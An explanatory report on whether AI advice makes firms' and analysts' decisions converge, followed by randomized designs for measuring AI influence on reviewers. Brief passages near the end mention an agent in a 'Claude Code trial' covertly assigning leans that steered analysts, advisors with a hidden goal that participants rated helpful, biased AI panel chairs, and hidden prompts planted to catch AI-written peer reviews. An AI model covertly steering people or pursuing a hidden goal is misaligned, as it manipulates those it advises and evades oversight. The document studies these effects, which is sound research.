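A growing firm might hire a data scientist and start looking for investments further afield at the same time. To check this, Crumling looked at firms that hired a venture partner instead. Those firms also made more investments, but only in the three main states. In a later summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), Crumling compared data-driven firms with firms that hired a general partner in the same year. The data-driven firms didn't increase their total investments any more than the others, but they made about 20% more investments a year outside their usual regions and industries.

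These findings are compatible with Bonelli's because the two sets of results measure different kinds of variety. For example, a firm in San Francisco might use its platform to find a payroll software company in Ohio that closely resembles ten earlier payroll companies. The firm would be investing in a familiar kind of business in a new location. The next table uses invented figures for a firm that makes 20 investments before adopting the technology and 20 after. A higher effective number means more variety.

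| | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Investments in the main states / elsewhere | 18 / 2 | 15 / 5 |
| Effective number of locations | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Familiar / new kinds of startup | 10 / 10 | 15 / 5 |
| Effective number of business types | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The same 20 investments become more varied by location but less varied by type of business, so a researcher who recorded only one of these characteristics would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

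The results on major successes look harder to reconcile. Crumling found that data-driven investments outside the main states were more likely to fail than those inside them, but also more likely to become major successes. Bonelli found that adopters funded fewer major successes overall. Both findings could be true if adopters did worse in the main states. Suppose each of the 20 startups in the example had a 5% chance of major success before adoption, for an expected total of 1. If the chance afterward is 3% in the main states and 6% elsewhere, the expected total falls to 0.75, even though investments elsewhere are twice as likely to become major successes.

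Investors also chose narrowly before they had these tools. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used survey and tax records on 121,936 French companies founded between 1998 and 2010. They trained an algorithm to predict which new companies would do well, then compared its predictions with investors' choices. Graduates of elite schools were about three times as likely to receive funding as their predicted success would justify. Founders based in Paris were about twice as likely, and men were 1.4 times as likely.

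A second model predicted which companies investors would fund. Given one funded and one unfunded company, it ranked the funded one higher 77% of the time, or 60% of the time when it used only the founder's gender, age and education. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

An algorithm could therefore lead firms to fund founders from more varied backgrounds but more similar businesses. Crumling's later summary reports that data-driven firms were particularly likely to fund first-time founders and people who hadn't attended elite universities, but those founders could still be starting businesses much like existing ones.

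### From scoring models to language models

The tools Bonelli studied differ from a chatbot that advises a board. Each firm built its own platform to predict how startups would perform, but the platforms were trained on much of the same historical data, which could lead firms to similar choices. Language models come from a few suppliers, answer open questions and produce arguments for their answers. Evidence that scoring models favor familiar startups therefore doesn't show that language models do.

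*Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital* (2025), a survey of European investors, found that AI use had risen markedly since 2022 and that screening was the most common use. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people at firms that make substantial use of AI, mostly in Europe and North America. These firms use language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini to turn pitch decks, call transcripts and financial documents into records they can search and compare.

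In the firms' accounts from the interviews, the search widens and then narrows sharply. One firm's system processes about 1,000 startups a week and reduces them to a few dozen. Another firm estimates that only the top 5% to 7% of founding teams get a partner's direct attention. People still make the final decision, but they choose from a list that software has already shortened.

How much this makes firms alike depends partly on how they set up their systems. Many small and medium-sized firms use commercial platforms that supply startup data, though they can choose their own filters. Some firms let more weak startups through so that the system won't exclude unusual founders. Based on interviews rather than measurements of portfolios, Hellmann and colleagues expect firms' AI capabilities to converge, but not necessarily their investment strategies.

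### Investment herding in China

The most direct evidence on generative AI and corporate investment points away from convergence. In *Blind imitation or rational decision-making?* (March 2026), Yongxiang Wang, Zhanhong Wu and Jun Zhang studied whether adopting generative AI changed how much Chinese companies followed one another's investments. They found less herding among adopters, according to *Generative AI May Reduce Corporate Herd Behavior*, an article on Securities.io. The effect was stronger in high-tech companies and in non-state-owned companies.

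Herding means following what others do, often because their choices seem to reveal something about the market. If a rival builds a factory, a company may infer that the rival expects demand to grow. The researchers suggest that AI lets companies form their own view earlier, so they have less need to wait and see what others do.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, offer some support for this mechanism. They repeated classic experiments on investment herding with language models in place of people, and the models herded less than people had. But the experiments didn't test decisions inside companies, where a manager can ignore a model's advice and copy a rival.

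The Securities.io article doesn't give the size of the effect in China or explain how the researchers identified adopters and measured herding. The choice of measure matters because companies can stop following their rivals and still become more alike. Suppose six companies in an industry don't use AI and each invest 10% of their assets, while four consult the same AI model and each invest 14%. The industry average is 11.6%. The AI users are 2.4 percentage points from the average and the others only 1.6, so a measure based on distance from the average would show less herding among the AI users, even though all four made the same choice. A measure of how strongly companies respond to rivals' past investments could also miss the similarity, because the four might be responding only to the AI. The article warns that companies using similar models may reach similar conclusions.

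Companies also chose whether to adopt AI. The article quotes the researchers' warning that management quality, technological capability and market position could affect both adoption and investment, making the estimate too high or too low. For example, suppose that 20% of innovative companies and 60% of other companies herd, whether or not they use AI. If three quarters of adopters are innovative, compared with one quarter of non-adopters, the herding rates are:

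adopters: 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%

non-adopters: 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%

In this example, adopters herd 20 percentage points less than non-adopters even though AI has no effect. The stronger result among high-tech companies doesn't rule out this explanation, because the best-managed of them may also have been the first to adopt AI.

### Analysts' forecasts

Financial analysts publish forecasts of the same companies' earnings, so researchers can compare many people's answers to one question. They can also compare analysts who lost access to ChatGPT with those who kept it, because Italy's data protection authority blocked the service for about a month in spring 2023. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 or, for paying users, GPT-4.

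Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so company news can't easily explain differences between the two groups. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, the Italian analysts used less AI, judging by software that detects AI-written text, and issued fewer forecasts. The drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing. The ban also reduced forecast accuracy and made analysts rely more on information about the industry.

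That last result hints that ChatGPT had made forecasts more varied. An analyst without time to study two banks' accounts might base both forecasts on the outlook for interest rates, which would make them more alike. Other analysts using the same outlook might also reach similar figures. But analysts who all asked ChatGPT to summarize the same accounts could end up with similar forecasts too, and reliance on industry information doesn't show which effect was larger.

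When analysts use the same AI, each one's forecast can become more accurate while their average becomes less accurate. Suppose a company earns €1.00 a share, and two analysts working alone forecast €0.80 and €1.20. Each is off by 20 cents, but their average is exactly right. If both use the same AI and forecast €1.10, each is off by only 10 cents, but their average is now 10 cents too high. An investor who relies on the average would prefer the first pair of forecasts.

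Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied Mercury, a tool for analysts that the data company FactSet introduced in December 2023. Mercury combines language models with FactSet's financial data. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to record the contents of analysts' reports from January 2022 to October 2024, covering 46,853 report-company pairs. They then compared how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed.

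Reports that cited FactSet came to include 26% more information sources, 24% broader topic coverage and 21% more methods of analysis, and analysts published them sooner after earnings announcements. But their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts, mainly among analysts who covered complex sets of companies, had small teams or revised several companies' forecasts on the same day. A machine-learning model using the same information showed no such decline, so Xue and colleagues conclude that busy analysts had more material than they could process. A citation doesn't prove that an analyst used Mercury, and some of the other analysts probably used ChatGPT, so the study compares groups with different access to AI.

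Reports can draw on more sources and still become more alike. Suppose one analyst uses sources A and B, and another uses C and D. If an AI tool leads both to add E and F, each report has twice as many sources, but the two reports now share two of the six sources used. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% after the launch, so more analysts were drawing on the same platform. This could make their forecasts more alike, but neither the citations nor the increase in content measures how far apart the forecasts are.

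### Similar text and similar strategy

Evidence of convergence often comes from writing because text is easier to compare than strategy. *Platform Content Convergence?* (Schaschek, 2025) compared the text of Airbnb listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. It found that the average similarity between pairs of listings differed significantly between the two periods.

To find out whether hosts' strategies had converged, a researcher would have to compare their prices, minimum stays and types of guest, not their listing descriptions. Two hosts can both use ChatGPT to describe "a bright, peaceful home near the center", while one charges €60 a night and accepts weekend guests and the other charges €2,500 a month and accepts only long stays. Two other hosts may write entirely different descriptions but make the same choices on all three.

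The same problem could affect future studies of venture capital. Bonelli's backward-similarity measure also relies on text, although the results on stock market listings and patents don't depend on how a startup describes itself. If founders ask the same few models to write their business descriptions, startups could appear more similar even if their businesses are as different as before. Researchers would need to check the text against products, customers or patents.

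### Whether strategies have converged

None of these studies shows that using AI gradually makes rival firms' strategies more alike. Bonelli's study comes closest. It provides good evidence that machine-learning tools moved venture capital firms toward familiar kinds of startup, but it doesn't compare the firms' portfolios with one another. For language models, the Chinese study suggests less imitation, and the studies of analysts don't establish whether similarity rises or falls. The theoretical reasons to expect convergence are therefore still largely untested on real strategic choices.

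Testing whether a shared AI model makes firms' choices converge would mean following pairs of firms over several years and measuring how much their choices overlap. Suppose the overlap rises from 20% to 35% between firms that consult the same model, and from 20% to 30% between firms that don't use AI. In the first group, 10 of the 15 points would reflect something else, such as a new market that attracted everyone, and only the other 5 could be due to the shared model. Even those might have another cause, because similar firms may choose the same AI supplier.

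Such a study would also take time. Researchers can compare portfolios soon after firms invest, but a startup funded in 2025 on a language model's advice may not go public until the 2030s. Until then, researchers can't know whether firms that use these models are also missing the rare major successes.

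## How an organization can measure the effect on its own decisions

Outsiders can see what a company chose after consulting AI, but not what it would have chosen otherwise. The company can find out by deciding at random when its staff see the AI's recommendation. This works best for decisions it makes often, such as which project proposals to fund.

### A study of quarterly project reviews

Suppose a company receives 100 project proposals each quarter. Each of its 20 reviewers reads five, ranks them and says whether the company should fund each one. A committee then funds 30. The company's AI system also recommends funding or rejecting every proposal. The company could test the system's influence in five steps:

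| Step | What happens | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| First view | Before any AI output, reviewers record their ranking, their funding decisions and the options they would consider | What reviewers think unaided |
| Timing | A coin flip for each proposal decides whether its reviewer sees the AI's recommendation | How far the recommendation changes decisions |
| Order | If the reviewer sees AI output and the project has two equally good options, another coin flip decides which one the AI presents first | Whether coming first gives an option an advantage |
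| Final decision | Reviewers decide again and give reasons, while the software logs what they saw and when | What changed after the first view |
| Outcome | The company tracks the funded projects | Whether the AI improved decisions |

Reviewers who don't see a recommendation also decide twice, because people sometimes change their minds just from a second look. The log of what reviewers saw matters because the reasons they give can leave out the AI's influence, as they did in the Claude Code trial.

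When the coin flip hides a recommendation, the AI still makes one, and the company stores it until the committee has voted. Comparing the stored recommendations with the votes shows how often reviewers would have agreed with the AI anyway. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a trial of this kind at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula based on age and criminal history recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw its recommendation in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 9.5.

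The timing test measures the recommendation's whole effect, including any useful information in it. The order test comes closer to isolating anchoring. Suppose a project could start with a regional pilot or a national launch, and people outside the review agree that both are sound. The AI argues for each, in random order. Every reviewer reads the same arguments, so if more of them choose the pilot when it comes first, the content of the arguments can't explain the difference. Reviewers might still assume that the AI prefers the first option, so the company should tell them the order is random.

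The company should base the timing test on funding decisions, not rankings. If the AI's praise moves one proposal up a reviewer's ranking, another has to move down, possibly one whose recommendation the reviewer never saw. The gap between the two groups of proposals would then exaggerate the AI's effect.

### How many decisions the study needs

Suppose the company wants to be able to detect an order effect in which 60% of reviewers choose the pilot when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. It uses the usual 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The number of decisions needed in each group is:

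*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.4, the result is 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 decisions per group and 190 in total. Reviewers see AI output on about 50 proposals a quarter. If half of those have two equally good options, collecting enough decisions for the order test takes about two years.

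The timing test takes longer when the effect is smaller. Detecting a rise in agreement from 50% to 70% takes about 90 decisions per group, or two quarters. Detecting a rise as small as the one in Dane County takes about 990 decisions per group, or five years.

These figures treat every decision as independent, but a cautious reviewer may choose the pilot every time. This matters if the company puts each reviewer in one group for the whole study. With five decisions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same person, the required number rises by a factor of:

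1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4

Each group then needs about 130 decisions, from 27 reviewers. The company has only 20 reviewers, and collecting more decisions from each would hardly help. Ten reviewers making 100 decisions each would provide as much information as about 92 independent decisions, still fewer than the 95 needed. Flipping a coin for each decision avoids the problem, because the cautious reviewer then contributes to both groups.

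### When reviewers change with use

Randomizing each decision separately has a drawback if people respond differently to AI as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes.

In one of their models, people become more likely to agree with the algorithm as they see more of its recommendations. Suppose a recommendation raises agreement by 20 percentage points for a newcomer and by 40 points for someone who sees one on every proposal. Reviewers who see one on half their proposals would fall in between, so the study would measure an effect of about 30 points, although full use of the system would produce 40. If reviewers instead tire of bad recommendations and start ignoring them, the study would overstate the effect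 of full use.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people start using the algorithm at staggered dates, others stop, and the rest always or never use it. Comparing new users with experienced ones shows the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just stopped with people who never started shows whether using the algorithm has made them better or worse at deciding alone. However, in one set of simulations with a fairly strong habit effect, the design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the algorithm's effect on accuracy better than separate coin flips did. A company with 20 reviewers would do better to keep the coin flips and check whether the effect grows or shrinks from quarter to quarter.

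### Whether the decisions got better

The company never learns how rejected projects would have turned out, so it can't count all its mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomized trial can still reveal whether a recommendation changes the number of mistakes. Suppose that after two quarters each group contains 100 proposals, and the committee has funded 30 from each:

| | Reviewer didn't see the recommendation | Reviewer saw the recommendation |
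|---|---|---|
| Funded and succeeded | 18 | 21 |
| Funded and failed | 12 | 9 |
| Rejected | 70 | 70 |

Let *T* be the number of proposals in each group that would succeed if funded. Nobody knows *T*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average. The mistakes are the funded projects that failed and the rejected ones that would have succeeded:

without the recommendation: 12 + (*T* − 18) = *T* − 6

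with the recommendation: 9 + (*T* − 21) = *T* − 12

Seeing the recommendation prevented an estimated six mistakes per 100 proposals, whatever *T* is. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. In Dane County, seeing the formula's recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

The method also requires that project teams not know whether their reviewer saw a recommendation, since a team that hears the AI backed its project might work harder or attract better staff. Each group needs its own budget as well. Otherwise a proposal that gains from the AI's support could take money from one in the other group, which would make the AI look more influential than it is.

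### What a board can do instead

A board that makes six major decisions a year would need almost 32 years to collect 190. A single year can't settle the question, however clear the pattern looks. Suppose the board approves the three acquisitions for which it saw a favorable AI recommendation and rejects the three for which it didn't. Even if the AI had no influence, three approvals and three rejections would split perfectly between the two groups, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold. The six decisions may also have little in common.

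The company can instead replay past decisions. If 24 managers each judge eight old cases, with a coin flip setting the order of the options each time, the company gets 192 decisions within weeks. The case files should contain only what the board knew at the time, and the managers shouldn't know what happened next. Well-known acquisitions should be excluded because their outcomes may appear in the AI's training data. Replays can't reproduce the pressure of a live decision.

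For live decisions, the company could have two panels independently estimate what an acquisition target is worth before the board meets. A coin flip would decide which panel sees the AI's valuation. If the AI has no influence, either panel is equally likely to come closer to the AI's figure. Over 12 acquisitions, the panel that saw the valuation would have to come closer in at least ten for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The test would miss many moderate effects. If that panel had a 75% chance of coming closer each time, the test would have only a 39% chance of detecting the influence.

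A group of companies can also pool its data. If 16 subsidiaries each make six comparable decisions a year and keep the same records, they will record 192 decisions in two years.

### Auditing noise

Parallel panels also show how much people disagree about the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, call this unwanted variation "noise". McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with Kahneman and Sibony, distinguishes it from bias, which is the average error. In a noise audit, several people judge the same case independently and the organization compares their answers. An investment firm that gave its analysts identical financial data found that two valuations differed by 44% on average, far more than its leaders had expected.

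*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes several sources of noise. One reviewer may be stricter than another on every proposal, two reviewers may react differently to a particular proposal, or one reviewer may judge the same proposal differently on different days. An AI recommendation could reduce all of these because everyone sees the same one, but less noise doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

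Suppose five reviewers working alone forecast a product's first-year sales at 60,000, 80,000, 100,000, 120,000 and 140,000 units. Five similar reviewers see an AI forecast of 140,000 and give it a weight of 0.6, so their forecasts run from 108,000 to 140,000. The average rises from 100,000 to 124,000, and the standard deviation falls from about 28,000 to 11,000. Whether this helps depends on the actual sales, because:

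average squared error = bias² + noise²

| Actual sales | Typical error without AI | Typical error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 41,000 | 13,000 |
| 90,000 | 30,000 | 36,000 |

Noise falls by the same amount in both rows. If sales reach 130,000, the reviewers' estimates have also moved closer to actual sales. If sales reach only 90,000, their estimates have moved further from actual sales, and the added bias outweighs the drop in noise.

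*Consistent but Biased*, a 2026 study of AI panels deciding whether to operate on patients, shows a similar trade-off. It compared panels whose AI chair had a neutral persona with panels whose chair had a different one. An autocratic chair changed nine majority rulings from not operating to operating and none the other way. An avoidant chair changed ten from operating to not operating and none the other way.

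The company can learn why its reviewers agree more without waiting for sales figures. It can replay an old case and show a third panel a forecast of 60,000 units. If those reviewers also give the forecast a weight of 0.6, their average will be 76,000 and their standard deviation again about 11,000. Reviewers within each panel would agree closely, but the averages of the two panels that saw forecasts would be 48,000 units apart, so the agreement must come from the forecast each panel saw. If both panels instead averaged about 100,000, something else in the AI's output, such as a list of comparable launches, probably helped them agree.

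This test shows whether reviewers moved toward the model's recommendation, but not whether they were right to. To find that out, the company needs to compare typical errors with and without the AI across many past cases with known results.

Reviewers have to answer before they talk to each other. According to UBS, Kahneman compares this to interviewing witnesses separately. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, he says that companies miss a chance to measure noise when one person prepares a case for a meeting, because people then tend to agree around that person's version. An AI-written summary could have the same effect. If both panels read one, the audit could miss the influence it had already had on everyone.

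### What can go wrong

Some reviewers will consult AI privately when the study hides the AI's recommendation. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban used one anyway. The true number is probably higher, because the check could catch only careless use.

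The AI's effect looks smaller if reviewers assigned to work without AI use it privately. Suppose 60% of reviewers choose an option after seeing the AI recommend it, and 40% would choose it without AI. If 30% of the no-AI group privately get the same recommendation, 46% of that group will choose the option. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 14, and the study needs about 196 decisions per group to detect it, instead of 95. The company shouldn't drop reviewers who admit to private use, because those who remain might be more skeptical of AI. It should keep all reviewers in the groups the coin flips assigned them to, and ask about private use anonymously.

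People may also avoid working without AI. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked software developers to submit tasks and then randomly banned AI on some of them. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was banned. The project company can reduce this problem by assigning the proposals itself and revealing hidden recommendations as soon as reviewers have made their final decisions. But the committee could then learn of those recommendations before it votes, so the company could no longer measure how the AI affected funding.

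Discussion can spread a recommendation to people who weren't supposed to see it. A reviewer who learns that the AI rejected one delivery app might tell a colleague with a similar proposal. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole groups or sites that rarely interact. This reduces leaks but requires more decisions, because people who work together tend to decide alike. The company should also lock in reviewers' decisions before the committee meets. Sibony warns that when a boss gives an assessment first, colleagues converge on it. If the boss has seen the AI's recommendation, it could influence the others even if nobody mentions the AI.

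Reviewers may also anchor on the first view they record, so the study could underestimate how much the AI influences people who normally see its recommendation first. The company can check by asking only a random half of reviewers for a first view. Suppose this share of final decisions matches the AI's recommendation:

| | Reviewer didn't see the recommendation | Reviewer saw the recommendation |
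|---|---|---|
| No first view recorded | 50% | 80% |
| First view recorded | 50% | 60% |

The AI raises agreement by 30 points when people don't record a first view and by 10 points when they do, so recording one reduces the AI's influence by 20 points. Confirming that reduction takes roughly 760 decisions, about four times as many as confirming a single 20-point effect. Most companies could reach that number only with replays or pooled data.

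The most serious risk is that secretly steering live decisions could make a real team lose its project. In the Claude Code trial, the analysts didn't know that the agent had assigned leans, but the farming cooperative was fictional. The company also can't count on reviewers to notice a problem. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which most participants called advisors with a hidden goal helpful.

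ICML's policy is a more open model. The conference announced in advance that it might randomly assign some reviewers to one of two sets of rules on AI use, within limits set by authors' and reviewers' choices. It said it would use the data to evaluate the policies and would compensate for any systematic difference between the two groups' scores. The project company could similarly tell reviewers and project teams that it randomizes the timing of recommendations and the order of options. It could also give someone outside the review the authority to stop the study.

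Secret checks for private AI use can also damage trust. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), one researcher objects that such checks put too much blame on reviewers. But Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it.

Telling reviewers about the study may affect the results, because they may examine recommendations more skeptically than usual. If the company needs a test in which people don't know what varies, it can replay old cases. Participants can agree beforehand to learn the details only afterward, and no live project depends on their answers.
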